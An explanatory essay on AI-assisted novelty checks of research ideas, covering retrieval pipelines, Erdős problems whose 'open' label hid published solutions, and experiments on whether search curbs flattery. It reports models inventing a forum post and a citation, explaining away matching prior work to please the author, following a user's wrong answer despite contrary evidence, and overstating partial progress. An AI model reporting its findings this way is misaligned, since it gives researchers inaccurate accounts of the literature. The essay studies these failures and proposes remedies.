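*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes the Idea Novelty Checker, which searches for papers close to an idea and then has a language model compare the idea with them.

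To begin the check, a language model writes search phrases based on the idea's keywords and on titles that a paper about it might have. The software sends these phrases to Semantic Scholar, a free index of academic papers. It also submits the whole idea to Semantic Scholar's passage search, which looks for similar snippets of about 500 words inside papers. If the researcher already has a few related papers, the software adds others that resemble them.

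The next two steps reduce this collection to a size that a model can compare carefully. An embedding model turns the idea and each paper into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software measures how close two vectors *a* and *b* are by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

It keeps the 100 papers closest to the idea. A language model then re-ranks them by purpose (the problem the work addresses), mechanism (the technical approach), evaluation and application domain. Papers that match the idea on all four go to the top, followed by those that share its application domain and purpose.

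Finally, a language model reads the titles and abstracts of the ten highest-ranked papers and classifies the idea as "novel" or "not novel", with reasons. Its prompt includes 15 examples that experts have judged. An idea counts as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them to a new domain.

Under this definition, a failed search can produce a wrong verdict even when the model makes no mistake. If the search misses the earlier paper that contains the idea, the idea may well differ from all ten papers retrieved, and the instructions then require the model to answer "novel".

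At several points, a search could fail to connect the "Semantic Resonance" proposal to the 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues. A query for "resonance graph" might not return the paper, which uses different terms. Passage search would have a better chance, because both texts describe scoring the similarity of pairs of answers. The paper would then have to get through both rounds of ranking. Even if it reached the top ten, only its title and abstract would appear there, and they might leave out the detail that shows the match.

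In their final comparison, Shahid and colleagues tested every system on 32 ideas, with the same ten papers for each idea. Their prompt agreed with the experts on 26 ideas (81%), and the prompt from Si and colleagues agreed on 25 (78%). The paper's claim of about 13% higher agreement comes from the ratio of two kappa scores, 0.59 and 0.52, which measure agreement beyond chance. The experts who labelled the test ideas had also supplied the examples in Shahid and colleagues' prompt, which may have helped it.

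### Removing the steps one at a time

Shahid and colleagues also ran the check with some steps removed, using 58 ideas that earlier work already covered. Of these, 45 came from published papers on language processing.

| Search method | Correctly called "not novel" | Average number of top-ten papers shared with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52 of 58 (89.7%) | 10 |
| Re-ranking by general relevance | 8 (13.8%) | 7.97 |
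| Embedding filter, no re-ranking | 6 (10.3%) | 7.93 |
| Passage search only | 5 (8.6%) | 2.88 |
| Keyword search only | 3 (5.2%) | 1.17 |

The poor results for keyword search and passage search are believable, since most of the papers they returned were different from the full system's. The second row is harder to explain, because re-ranking by general relevance changed only about two papers in ten, yet the number of correct verdicts fell from 52 to 8. For retrieval to be the cause, the decisive paper would have to be among those two for at least 44 of the 58 ideas. An embedding filter should also match an idea with the paper it came from fairly easily. Counting how often the answering paper reached the top ten would show whether retrieval caused the drop. Without that count, the table is good evidence that keyword search is not enough, but weak evidence for how much re-ranking by purpose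 and mechanism helps.

The set also contained no open questions, so these scores don't measure false alarms. Shahid and colleagues left out the ideas labelled novel because a different set of retrieved papers could change the correct label.

### A check for conference submissions

Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to finished papers in *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”*, presented at the language-processing conference EACL. Their pipeline starts with the works a submission cites. It adds results from five Semantic Scholar queries, discards anything published after the submission date, and ranks the rest by embedding and then with a language model. It keeps 20 papers and uses their abstracts and introductions. GPT-4.1 then summarises the research area, compares each claimed contribution with the closest earlier work, and writes a short assessment.

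Afzal and colleagues tested the pipeline on 182 submissions to ICLR 2025. Its conclusion about novelty matched the human reviewers' in 75.3% of cases, while two human reviewers of the same paper agreed in 62.8%. OpenReviewer and DeepReviewer, two systems that write full reviews, matched the human reviewers' conclusions in 46.8% and 51.5% of cases.

The comparison with humans makes the pipeline look somewhat better than it is. GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, rewrote the reviewers' scattered remarks into the reference texts, and judged whether the two agreed. Afzal and colleagues had also designed their prompts after studying reviews of the same 182 papers. In a small blind comparison with human assessments, three doctoral students preferred the pipeline's assessment in 36% of the pairs and called 41% ties, which suggests roughly comparable quality.

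The pipeline can also agree with a reviewer without finding the relevant earlier paper, because the reviewer may have missed it too. When the pipeline's overall tone differed from a reviewer's, it was usually more favourable. It shifted towards a positive assessment in 16.3% of comparisons and towards a negative one in 3.0%, compared with 6.7% and 15.0% for pairs of human reviewers. The experiment cannot show whether missed papers or general leniency caused the difference.

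The pipeline's search uses the submission's own references, which a researcher with an early idea does not yet have. On 100 submissions, Afzal and colleagues compared the full search with a keyword search that ignored these references. The keyword search returned only 32% of the full search's top ten papers, so the references evidently help a great deal in finding related papers.

### Published answers to "open" Erdős problems

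Mathematics is an unusually good test of searching because one can often establish exactly whether an old paper answers a question. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems scattered across his papers. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, collects them on a website that labels each one open or solved. At the end of October 2025, it listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open.

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the label "open" means, in practice, roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. A novelty verdict of "nothing found" also comes from an unsuccessful search.

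Sawhney noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to have stayed unsolved for so long. He told Scientific American that he would once have used Google, but he gave the problem to ChatGPT instead. It comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, too many for a person to check quickly. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the web page.

He and Sellke then ran a similar search on every problem listed as open. They gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to look for a solution or partial progress despite the label. It found published solutions to 10 problems and noteworthy partial results on 10 others. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced the 10 solutions as new. The search had worked, but the executive had mistaken the "open" label for evidence that no solution existed.

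### Why earlier searches had missed them

Several of these papers had escaped mathematicians for decades, for reasons that apply to other fields too.

The most common difficulty is probably that the earlier work uses different terms. Problem 515 asks about an integral along a path for a certain kind of complex function. A 1984 paper answers it by proving something more general about "subharmonic" functions, but it doesn't mention Erdős or his problem, so a search for the question's terms was unlikely to find it. The paper relevant to problem 750 was even harder to recognize, because its theorem was about a slightly different object. GPT-5 supplied the short extra step that turned the theorem into an answer to a partial version of the question, which a search engine that only compares texts cannot do.

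An answer can also appear in a paper about something else. Christian Pommerenke dealt with problem 1043 in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the standard review of that paper missed the comment. A tool that reads only abstracts or introductions, as both of the automated checks above do when they compare papers, would probably miss it too.

The comment relied on a 1959 paper in German that contained most of the work. GPT-5 translated and explained the proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them. English queries may not match foreign-language text, and there is little evidence on how well automated novelty checks handle such text. Afzal and colleagues tested only English manuscripts and reviews.

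Old papers can be hard to find because they may exist only as scans with poor searchable text, and they may predate the question itself. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an example Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later. Nobody could have found Hall's paper by following citations to the problem.

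A search can miss recent work because the index hasn't added it yet or is no longer updated. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives AI systems an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers to help them solve problems, but the library ends in 2022, so it would be a poor tool for checking novelty in 2026. New results can also appear while a check is under way. Other people independently obtained the same results on five of the problems in Feng and colleagues' paper between the first evaluations in December 2025 and the paper's publication.

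Some earlier solutions never appeared in research papers, so a search limited to journals and preprints would be unlikely to find them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives problem 397 as an example of a supposedly open problem whose solution already existed. After AI systems solved it, people discovered that it was a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

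### Preprints and forum posts

The same limitation matters for AI alignment, where much work first appears on the public discussion forum LessWrong or the related Alignment Forum, and some posts never become papers. The Idea Novelty Checker and the conference pipeline both search Semantic Scholar, so they would normally miss those posts. A chatbot with general web access can reach them because they are public, but it is unclear how reliably it would find the right one. Neither Shahid and colleagues nor Afzal and colleagues measured coverage of forums, and Sawhney and Sellke's search concerned mathematics.

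Relevant work on the Erdős problems can appear in comment threads. Quanta Magazine describes how the mathematician Wouter van Doorn posted progress on one problem as a comment on its page, where Terence Tao questioned and then accepted the argument the same day. In another case, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a solution to problem 205 that Feng and colleagues found similar in spirit to an informal argument van Doorn had left in that problem's thread, which a search of papers alone would have missed.

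Models can also invent forum posts. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many parity checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. GPT-5 falsely replied that one of them had already asked this on a question-and-answer site for theoretical computer science and had received an answer.

Preprints are easier to find because Semantic Scholar and other scholarly indexes cover arXiv, the main preprint server. But GPT-5 did not mention a relevant arXiv preprint when it worked with Guruswami and Gopalan. After they challenged its first arguments, it produced an elegant proof of a lower bound, and they then found a construction showing that the bound was exact. They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result on arXiv nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his.

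When they later opened a new session and asked GPT-5 Pro what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper and the relevant theorem. They had changed both the model and the request, so either might explain the improvement. Still, asking a model to solve a problem is different from asking who has solved it, and a researcher should ask the second question separately. It also helps to search again once there is a solution, using the terms in it, because a paper that answers the question may share those terms even if it describes the question differently.

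A researcher can measure a search tool's forum coverage much as they would measure a model's recall, by taking ideas from 30 posts in their own area, including some obscure ones, and counting how often the tool finds the right post. If it finds 18, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 42% to 75%. Although wide, this interval shows that a failed search of the forums leaves considerable doubt about whether an idea has already been posted. The researcher should find the 30 posts some other way, because choosing them with the same tool would make its coverage look better than it is.

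### How often earlier answers turned up

After the GPT-5 search, Google DeepMind ran a larger experiment on the same website. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, on the 700 problems then listed as open. An automated check reduced the responses to 212 that might be correct. Human mathematicians reached a definite judgment on 200 of these and found that 137 were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them answered the problem Erdős had intended.

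The latest version of the paper, from February 5, 2026, counts four of those 13 problems as apparently new results and nine as already solved in the literature. An earlier version gave five and eight. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of records up to October 2026, still uses the older figures, while Google DeepMind's own announcement (2026) gives four. The number of apparently new results was once as high as nine. The reductions all came from difficulties with the literature, not from mathematical mistakes.

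For five of the nine problems studied, Aletheia itself identified the published solution. For the other four, it worked out a correct solution, and human auditors later found an earlier one. A 1981 paper answers one of these four, problem 1089, in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors realising that they had settled an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not copied the four solutions directly, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed them during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

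They also found that checking the literature and the intended meaning of each problem took longer than any other step. Even for the four remaining results, they think it plausible that someone found the answer years earlier but never published it because it seemed unimportant.

A community wiki that tracks AI work on the Erdős problems provides a wider record. Jiang and colleagues counted its entries in September 2026, but the page was no longer being updated by then and its data ended on June 30.

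| Type of AI contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| Little human involvement, no comparable literature identified | 57 |
| Little human involvement, comparable literature found afterwards | 24 |
| Little human involvement, built on comparable literature known beforehand | 37 |
| AI-assisted literature search | 77 |

The first two rows give a rough estimate of how often earlier work surfaced after an AI system had produced a result that seemed to have no precedent:

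24 ÷ (24 + 57) ≈ 30%

The 95% interval is about 21% to 40%, but the main source of uncertainty is comparable work that nobody has found yet. The first row counts problems for which nobody had identified such work by the last update. Finding it later would move those problems to the second row, so the share is likely to rise even if nobody adds a new result.

Other features of the record could move the estimate either way. The wiki mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. Its categories overlap, so a problem may appear in more than one row. "Comparable" literature may contain a closely related result without fully answering the question. The wiki also does not count failed attempts, so the 30% applies to problems on which AI produced something worth recording. Those problems may be easier than average, and easy problems are more likely to have forgotten solutions.

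The proportion was higher in the early cases. After AI solved problem 728 in January 2026, Tao wrote that in most previous cases someone had later found a solution in the literature. The share may have been lower by June because stronger models could solve problems nobody had solved before, or because people searched better before announcing results. It may also have been lower because many of the results were recent and people had had less time to find earlier work.

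Whether a result counts as new also depends on whether the search is for a new proof or a new answer. Feng and colleagues list problem 281 among the new AI results because the AI's proof differs from one already in the literature. That proof may be valuable to a mathematician interested in proofs, but the result isn't new to a researcher asking whether anyone had already answered the question.

As of August 2026, Bloom's website still listed 652 problems as open. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. They make an exception for three that were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers, including the unit distance conjecture, which asks how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane. A famous problem is much less likely to have a forgotten solution,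 because the specialists who would have noticed one had been looking for years. Bloom selected 68 of the open problems for a benchmark, based on their mathematical interest and difficulty, and most of these have also attracted a lot of attention. The claim that the 68 have no published solution still rests on unsuccessful searches, though probably more thorough ones than usual.

### Why "nothing found" is weaker evidence than "found"

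A researcher can read a paper that a search found and confirm that it answers the question, however poor the search was. When a search finds nothing, the researcher has no document to check, so that result is only as reliable as the search.

Someone still has to read any paper the search finds, because the match can be mistaken. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, but it sometimes overstated partial progress. Whether the 1984 paper answers problem 515 depends on a technical detail in its definition of a subharmonic function. In the same collection, the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes asking GPT-5 Pro for more detail about a result and receiving an invented reference. When he objected, it cited a relevant paper but named the wrong authors. Reading the document resolves all of these doubts, but a search that finds nothing leaves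 no document to check.

The strength of "nothing found" depends on how often the search misses work that exists. Let *m* be the share of studied questions for which the search fails to find the answering work. From even odds, and assuming that the search never reports a false match, Bayes' rule gives:

chance open after finding nothing = 1 ÷ (1 + *m*)

Aletheia failed to identify the published solution for four of the nine studied problems, which gives an *m* of about 44%. Finding nothing would then raise the chance that a question is open from 50% to only about 69%. If the search missed only 10% of answering papers, finding nothing would raise the chance to about 91%. The 44% estimate is very rough because it comes from nine problems, and the agent was trying to solve them as well as look them up. It also leaves out any solutions that the auditors missed, and counting those would make *m*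 higher.

Repeating a search helps less than it seems to, because every attempt can fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that no search can find 20% of the papers that answer a question, perhaps because they are forum posts missing from the index, and that each search misses a quarter of the rest. The first search misses 40% of the papers, and later searches can never bring that below 20%. If each search instead had an independent 60% chance of finding any given paper, a few searches would find nearly all of them.

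| Searches that found nothing | Chance open if every miss is independent | Chance open if 20% of the work is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 82% |
| Many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 83% |

*Both columns start from even odds.*

To get past 83%, the researcher has to search elsewhere or differently. They can try the vocabulary of a neighbouring field, ask for a more general theorem or method that would include the idea, or search in other languages and on the forums where people in the area post. They can also ask a specialist. Feng and colleagues' count of new results fell further after they showed their solutions privately to outside experts, and again after they published them.

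Bloom, Tao and others have begun posting unsuccessful AI searches to the Erdős website. Sawhney and Sellke call such a search a "soft certificate" that a published solution is unlikely to exist. Readers can judge its value only if the post includes the date, tool, queries and places searched. They can then search elsewhere instead of repeating it.

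## Why search may leave flattery in place

A search can give the model the earlier paper, but the model must still compare it with the researcher's idea and report the result. In many chatbots, the same model also writes the search queries. A tendency to flatter the user could affect any of these steps, and a better search engine would not remove it.

### Where flattery could act

Flattery can first enter a search through the choice of queries. Search engines often rank documents by how close they are in meaning to the query. *FVA-RAG* (2025) warns that a query built on a user's false premise can therefore return documents that support it, which it calls "premise-confirming retrieval bias". Novelty searches avoid some of this bias because the documents most similar to an idea are also the most likely to show that it is old. They lose this advantage when the query repeats the author's framing,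 such as the coined term "resonance graph", instead of describing the method. Similarly, a search for gaps in current uncertainty methods would mostly return papers that describe gaps.

A model can search one-sidedly even when there is no user to please. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) looks for confirmation bias in the evidence models select when they gather their own to explore hypotheses, not in how they interpret it. A poor set of queries is therefore weak evidence of flattery unless the same model searches better when the idea belongs to a stranger.

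The model also chooses which results to open and when to stop searching. If it stops after reading two loosely related papers, it can cite them to support a judgment that the idea is new.

Flattery probably has the most opportunity to affect a novelty judgment when the model compares the idea with earlier work. No two pieces of research are identical, so a model can always find a difference and treat it as important. *Is this Idea Novel?* reports that models consistently tried to find some novel aspect in an idea even when it had none. The paper suggests that the models' long justifications were probably an attempt to satisfy the user, but it did not test that explanation.

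Finally, the model can flatter the researcher in how it words the verdict. It can call the idea original in the first paragraph and list the decisive paper near the end as "related work". Each sentence might be defensible, but the researcher would still wrongly conclude that the idea is new.

Small shifts at each step add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets each of these four steps right 98% of the time for a stranger's idea and 90% of the time for the user's. It would report the earlier paper for about 92% of strangers' ideas and 66% of users' ideas. A tester who examined only one step would see a difference of 8 points, but the full difference is about 27.

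### Finding the right paper and explaining it away

An invented exchange about the "Semantic Resonance" proposal shows how this could happen. A researcher presents the proposal as their own, and the model's search returns the 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues. The model replies that the new method varies the prompt, uses a different tool to compare the answers and summarises the graph differently. It concludes that the idea is new because no earlier work measures "resonance".

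The differences are real. Setting the two methods side by side shows how little they change.

| Part | The proposal | Lin and colleagues | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell when a language model is unsure | Tell when a language model is unsure | Same |
| Answers | Several, under different prompts | Several, sampled for one question | Small difference |
| Pairwise check | A language model checks consistency | Word overlap or a small classifier | Same step, different tool |
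| Structure | Graph of answers linked by mutual support | Graph of answers linked by similarity | Same |
| Result | Uncertainty from the graph's shape | Uncertainty from the graph | Same step, different formula |

The model could call the idea novel without violating the definition that Shahid and colleagues use. Under that definition, a difference in mechanism alone can make an idea novel, and using a language model in place of a classifier is such a difference. The definition does not specify how large the difference has to be, so the model has to judge that itself.

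An authorship test could show whether flattery influenced that decision. If the model tells the user that the language-model check makes the idea new, but tells a stranger that it is a minor change to a known method, its standard depends on who is asking.

### Experiments that vary the user's opinion and the evidence

None of the experiments found for this question concerns novelty. The closest ones involve factual questions, and their results differ on how much retrieval protects against flattery.

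Koopman and Zuccon (2025) report the more encouraging result in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*. They gave four models, all now old, 50 popular myths about psychology, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. With neutral wording, the models accepted between 8% and 24% of the myths. They generally accepted more when the user wrote "I truly believe" before the myth, and fewer when the user expressed scepticism. When Koopman and Zuccon added one passage from a large web collection to each prompt, the user's attitude seemed to matter far less.

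In this design the software searched for the myth itself, so the user's attitude could not influence which passage it retrieved. The prompts with a passage also asked for help answering a question, which may have slightly changed the models' behaviour. The models seem to have followed the passage whether or not it was right. When Koopman and Zuccon replaced the retrieved passage with one that a model had written in support of the myth, acceptance of the myth reached 65% for Llama 3.3 70B, 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41% for GPT-4o, but only 4% for Llama 4. A passage can therefore outweigh the user's opinion, but whether this helps depends on who or what chose the passage.

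Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, let the models choose what to search for and read. They created collections of 19 to 29 very short documents about fictional people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. Some documents supported the right answer to a question and others supported a wrong one. A model could make up to eight tool calls, each to search or to open a document. In one version, the user only asked the question. In the other, the user also said they believed the wrong answer but were unsure, and asked the model to check.

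The wrong suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. It made the other six models with usable results less accurate, and they failed at different steps.

| Effect of the user's wrong suggestion | Accuracy lost | Fall in trials where search returned contrary evidence | Fall in trials where the model opened it | Followed the user after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
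| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 55.5 points | 55.0 points | 12% of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% of 66 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% of 51 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% of 135 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% of 146 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% of 148 |

Luna opened a document supporting the right answer in only 41 of 200 trials, compared with about 151 when the user offered no opinion. Sol did badly for the same reason, yet it never followed the user once it had opened such a document. For these two models the harm came almost entirely from the search. MiniMax usually opened the contrary evidence and then gave the user's answer anyway in nearly half of those cases, which is much closer to explaining a paper away. (The last column may slightly overstate this, because it counts any wrong answer that mentions the user's candidate.)

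This is the best available evidence that a user's opinion can still influence a model after it searches, but it does not show that flattery is the cause. Xiao and Yu note that trust in the user or ordinary confirmation bias would explain the results equally well. They did not include the control that BASIL uses, in which a third party holds the same belief. The search tool could also explain the results for Luna and Sol. It matched keywords, so a model that copied the suggested name into its query would mostly get back documents containing that name. A researcher's coined term could skew a literature search in the same way, without any flattery.

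These users openly invited correction, so a researcher who hopes for good news may also put more pressure on a model than they did. But the three unaffected Claude models show that a model can receive a wrong opinion, run its own search and still answer correctly.

### Comparison can fail when nobody has a stake

Some mistakes that novelty judges make after a search would happen no matter whose idea it was. Sternlicht and colleagues measured these mistakes in six judges, in a study where no user had a stake in the verdict. Their experiment therefore shows that a judge can compare an idea with earlier papers incorrectly even when it has those papers, but it doesn't show that flattery persists after a search.

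Each judge received the abstracts of five related papers with each idea. Only some judges made statistically significant gains, the largest being 16 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 became much better at choosing between a human idea and a generated one, while Opus 4.6 hardly changed. When other models had written the generated ideas, the abstracts sometimes made the verdicts significantly worse.

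Five abstracts may have been too few, so Sternlicht and colleagues built an agent that could search arXiv without limit. It ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any of the six judges, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 when judging ideas one at a time. Opus 4.6 scored 11 points higher with the five abstracts, at a tenth of the cost. Unlimited search was therefore not enough to make an accurate judge, but we can't tell whether the searches helped or hurt Sol because it never judged the same ideas without them.

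Two systems built to check novelty did worse still: the Idea Novelty Checker from Shahid and colleagues, and the judge from AI-Scientist, an automated research system. The AI-Scientist judge can search Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds before it decides. The cheapest prompt without search beat both systems by 8 to 29 points, at as little as one thirty-second of the cost.

| Judging 308 human and generated ideas | F1 on novel ideas | F1 on other ideas | Macro-F1 | Cost |
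|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, prompt only | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | $2.59 |
| Opus 4.6 in AI-Scientist | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | $82.05 |
| Opus 4.6 in Idea Novelty Checker | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 | $30.66 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt only | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | $4.77 |
| GPT-5.4 in AI-Scientist | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.48 | $28.41 |
| GPT-5.4 in Idea Novelty Checker | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.53 | $31.10 |

*F1 is the score for each kind of idea, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. "Prompt only" means low reasoning effort and no search.*

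In the GPT-5.4 rows, the model seldom recognised a novel idea inside AI-Scientist but called far too many ideas novel inside the Idea Novelty Checker. Both systems judged the same ideas, and neither had an author to please, so the software around a model can produce a lenient verdict that looks just like flattery.

This experiment was a slightly unfair test of literature searches. The labels record whether an idea met the standard of a top conference, and the researchers assumed that the generated ideas did not. A shallow combination of existing ideas that nobody has published would count as "not novel", although a search would correctly find no earlier version. Searches are better suited to finding out whether an idea has already been studied, which this experiment did not measure.

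Sternlicht and colleagues also read GPT-5.4's reasoning on ten of the 22 ideas that it judged correctly without papers and incorrectly with them. One idea combined two mathematical tools for comparing probability distributions, which a conference reviewer had praised. Without papers, the judge also thought the combination was new. After reading a paper on each tool, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". The judge changed its mind in the other direction on the generated proposal for computer representations of taste and smell, which it had first called "a broad composition of known components". It decided the proposal was new because none of the five retrieved papers covered the whole idea.

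The judge's instructions were to assess novelty relative to the supplied papers, which probably encouraged both mistakes. Still, GPT-5.4's overall score on this set rose by 1.9 points with retrieval, so the abstracts probably corrected at least about as many verdicts as they made wrong.

Supplying one very close paper can also have little effect on a novelty grade. Zyskind took 20 conference submissions that reviewers had rated low for novelty and paired each with a paper that a reviewer had cited but the submission had not. Each paper differed from its submission in only one core part. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded every submission with and without the paired paper, again with no author hoping for a high grade. Only three of the 40 grades changed, all from 3 to 2.

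### Reasons to expect search to help

When the earlier paper plainly answers the question, current models nearly always say so. For each question that had already been studied, Zyskind supplied a paper that answered it and asked about the literature as a user about to start a research project. The six frontier systems plainly reported the prior study in 88% to 100% of their ordinary answers, and in 97% overall. Failures from all causes made up at most 12% of any system's answers, so flattery had at most a small effect on them.

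That limit applies to a fairly easy test. The user did not express a hope for any particular answer, and the match was probably easier to see than the one between "Semantic Resonance" and its source. The models also did not do the searching themselves, so flattery could not affect the search.

Models do respond to evidence that contradicts the user. When the models that Shapira and colleagues tested changed their answers, they usually sided with a credible source over the user, and a published paper is normally a credible source. *SWAY* (2026) found that models reasoning step by step agreed with a premise in the user's question 42–43% of the time with no added evidence and 57–59% of the time with supporting evidence. With refuting evidence, they still agreed 28–32% of the time.

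Search also makes a flattering answer easier to check. If a model without search says only that an idea is new, the researcher has nothing to examine. If a model with search names the paper by Lin and colleagues and then argues that the idea is still new, the researcher can read the paper and judge that argument. This works only if the model names the paper and the researcher reads it with an open mind, which researchers may be less willing to do when a thesis depends on the answer.

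Search should leave little room for flattery when the match is obvious. The risk is greater for ideas like "Semantic Resonance", where the earlier paper uses different words and the verdict depends on how much weight the model gives to small differences. Nobody has yet measured that risk when a hopeful author asks for the verdict.

### Remedies and their costs

Hiding authorship is the easiest remedy. The researcher describes the idea in neutral words, leaves out whose it is and what answer they hope for, and submits it in a fresh session. A model cannot respond to cues that are missing from the request, so this works even if nobody knows how strongly the model reacts to them. The researcher should also switch off the chatbot's memory, since in the first experiment of *MemSyco-Bench*, misleading details remembered about the user made all three models less accurate.

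This loses some context, especially when the idea grew out of a long conversation with the same chatbot. Neutral wording may not be enough to prevent flattery, because a model can assume that whoever asks about an idea is its author. Calling it a stranger's idea would counter that assumption but might make the model too harsh. The researcher can try both wordings and look closely at any idea that gets different verdicts.

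A second remedy is to separate the search from the comparison. One session receives the anonymous idea and returns the closest papers without giving a verdict. Another session, with no search tool, compares the idea with those papers. Because this session has not already given a verdict, its comparison can't be biased toward an earlier one.

Another experiment by Xiao and Yu gives some indirect support for this arrangement. They varied whether the first document in the search results supported the wrong answer or the right one. When models searched and opened documents themselves, putting the document that supported the wrong answer first raised the share of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in only one model. The documents were about 18 words long and the two set-ups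 differed in other ways, so the same may not hold for research papers. Separation also requires a second session, and it cannot recover a paper that the first session missed.

A table that compares the idea with the closest paper part by part makes it harder to claim a vague difference, whoever fills it in. The table covers the task or setting, the method, the outcome and the study design. For each part, the model quotes the relevant passage, states whether the idea differs, and explains what someone who knew the earlier paper would learn from the difference. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference would justify the project, because it is tempting to lower the standard after seeing the result.

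The table should cover one paper at a time. Otherwise, a judge may match each part of an idea to a different paper and dismiss a new combination as too direct to count, as happened with the two mathematical tools. The table should also use full texts where possible. Zyskind found that when Astra checked its cited papers using only their abstracts, 73% of its corrected answers to 30 studied questions still included the paper that answered the question. With full texts, all of them did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept every answering paper either way. Full texts take longer to process and may be behind a paywall. The table can still contain a generous reading of a paper, but the quotations let the researcher check it.

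A more aggressive approach is to tell the judge to assume that an earlier paper contains the idea, then to find that paper and show where the two differ. Gupta and Pruthi gave the experts in their study a similar instruction. It pushes the judge in the opposite direction to flattery, but nobody seems to have tested whether it cancels the effect of an author who hopes the idea is new.

Related instructions have had mixed results. Xiao and Yu gave models a user's wrong suggestion and told them to search for evidence against their leading answer. Accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, but MiniMax's fell by 10.5 points even though it opened contrary evidence more often. GLM-5 improved while opening almost the same amount of contrary evidence as it had without the instruction.

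The main drawback of presuming overlap is false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruction leads a model to call 95% of studied ideas and 30% of open ideas "studied". If the two kinds are equally common, about a quarter of its "studied" verdicts will be wrong. The researcher can catch many of these errors by insisting on a named paper and reading it. But models already tend to make open questions sound partly answered, and the instruction could worsen this. It is sensible to try it first on some ideas known to be open, particularly since Sternlicht and colleagues found that one sentence stating a presumption in a prompt could change more than half of a judge's verdicts.

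The last remedy is to ask a human expert, whose time is best spent comparing the idea with earlier work. The professor who checked idea pairs for Sternlicht and colleagues took about five hours over 30 pairs, or ten minutes each. Gupta and Pruthi's experts, who had to find the source themselves, often needed more than an hour per document. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it supports having software collect the candidates and giving the expert the idea with the two or three closest papers. A supervisor or friend may soften the verdict out of politeness, as people worry a chatbot will, so it is better to ask someone with no stake in the project and, if possible, to withhold the author's name.

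## When models make new ideas sound old

Zyskind tested six frontier systems in late 2026, and all six made the opposite error of presenting an open question as partly answered. Such responses discourage researchers and may also lead a reviewer to undervalue the paper that answers the question.

### Forty open questions

Zyskind used his set of 40 recent open questions, taken from the abstracts of highly rated papers at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the systems were trained, and reviewers had accepted them as new. He removed names that the papers coined. Reviewers can miss earlier work, so one or two of the questions may not be open. The questions also come from one area of machine learning, and the size of the error in other fields is unknown.

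Each system first gave an ordinary answer to a user who was about to start a research project and wanted to know whether the question had already been studied. The system could search arXiv for papers from before the conference deadline, except the paper that answered the question. Then, in a fresh session, the same system received the papers it had found and answered YES (studied) or NO, with a probability.

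Two AI models then sorted the ordinary answers into "studied", "hedged" and "open". An answer counted as open only if it said the question had not been studied and its description of earlier work fit that claim. An answer that called the question open but said related work had already covered most of it counted as hedged.

GPT-6 Astra answered NO to 39 of the 40 questions (97.5%) but plainly called only three of them open (7.5%). Its reporting gap, the first share minus the second, is 90 percentage points.

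| System | Judged open when forced | Plainly called open | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

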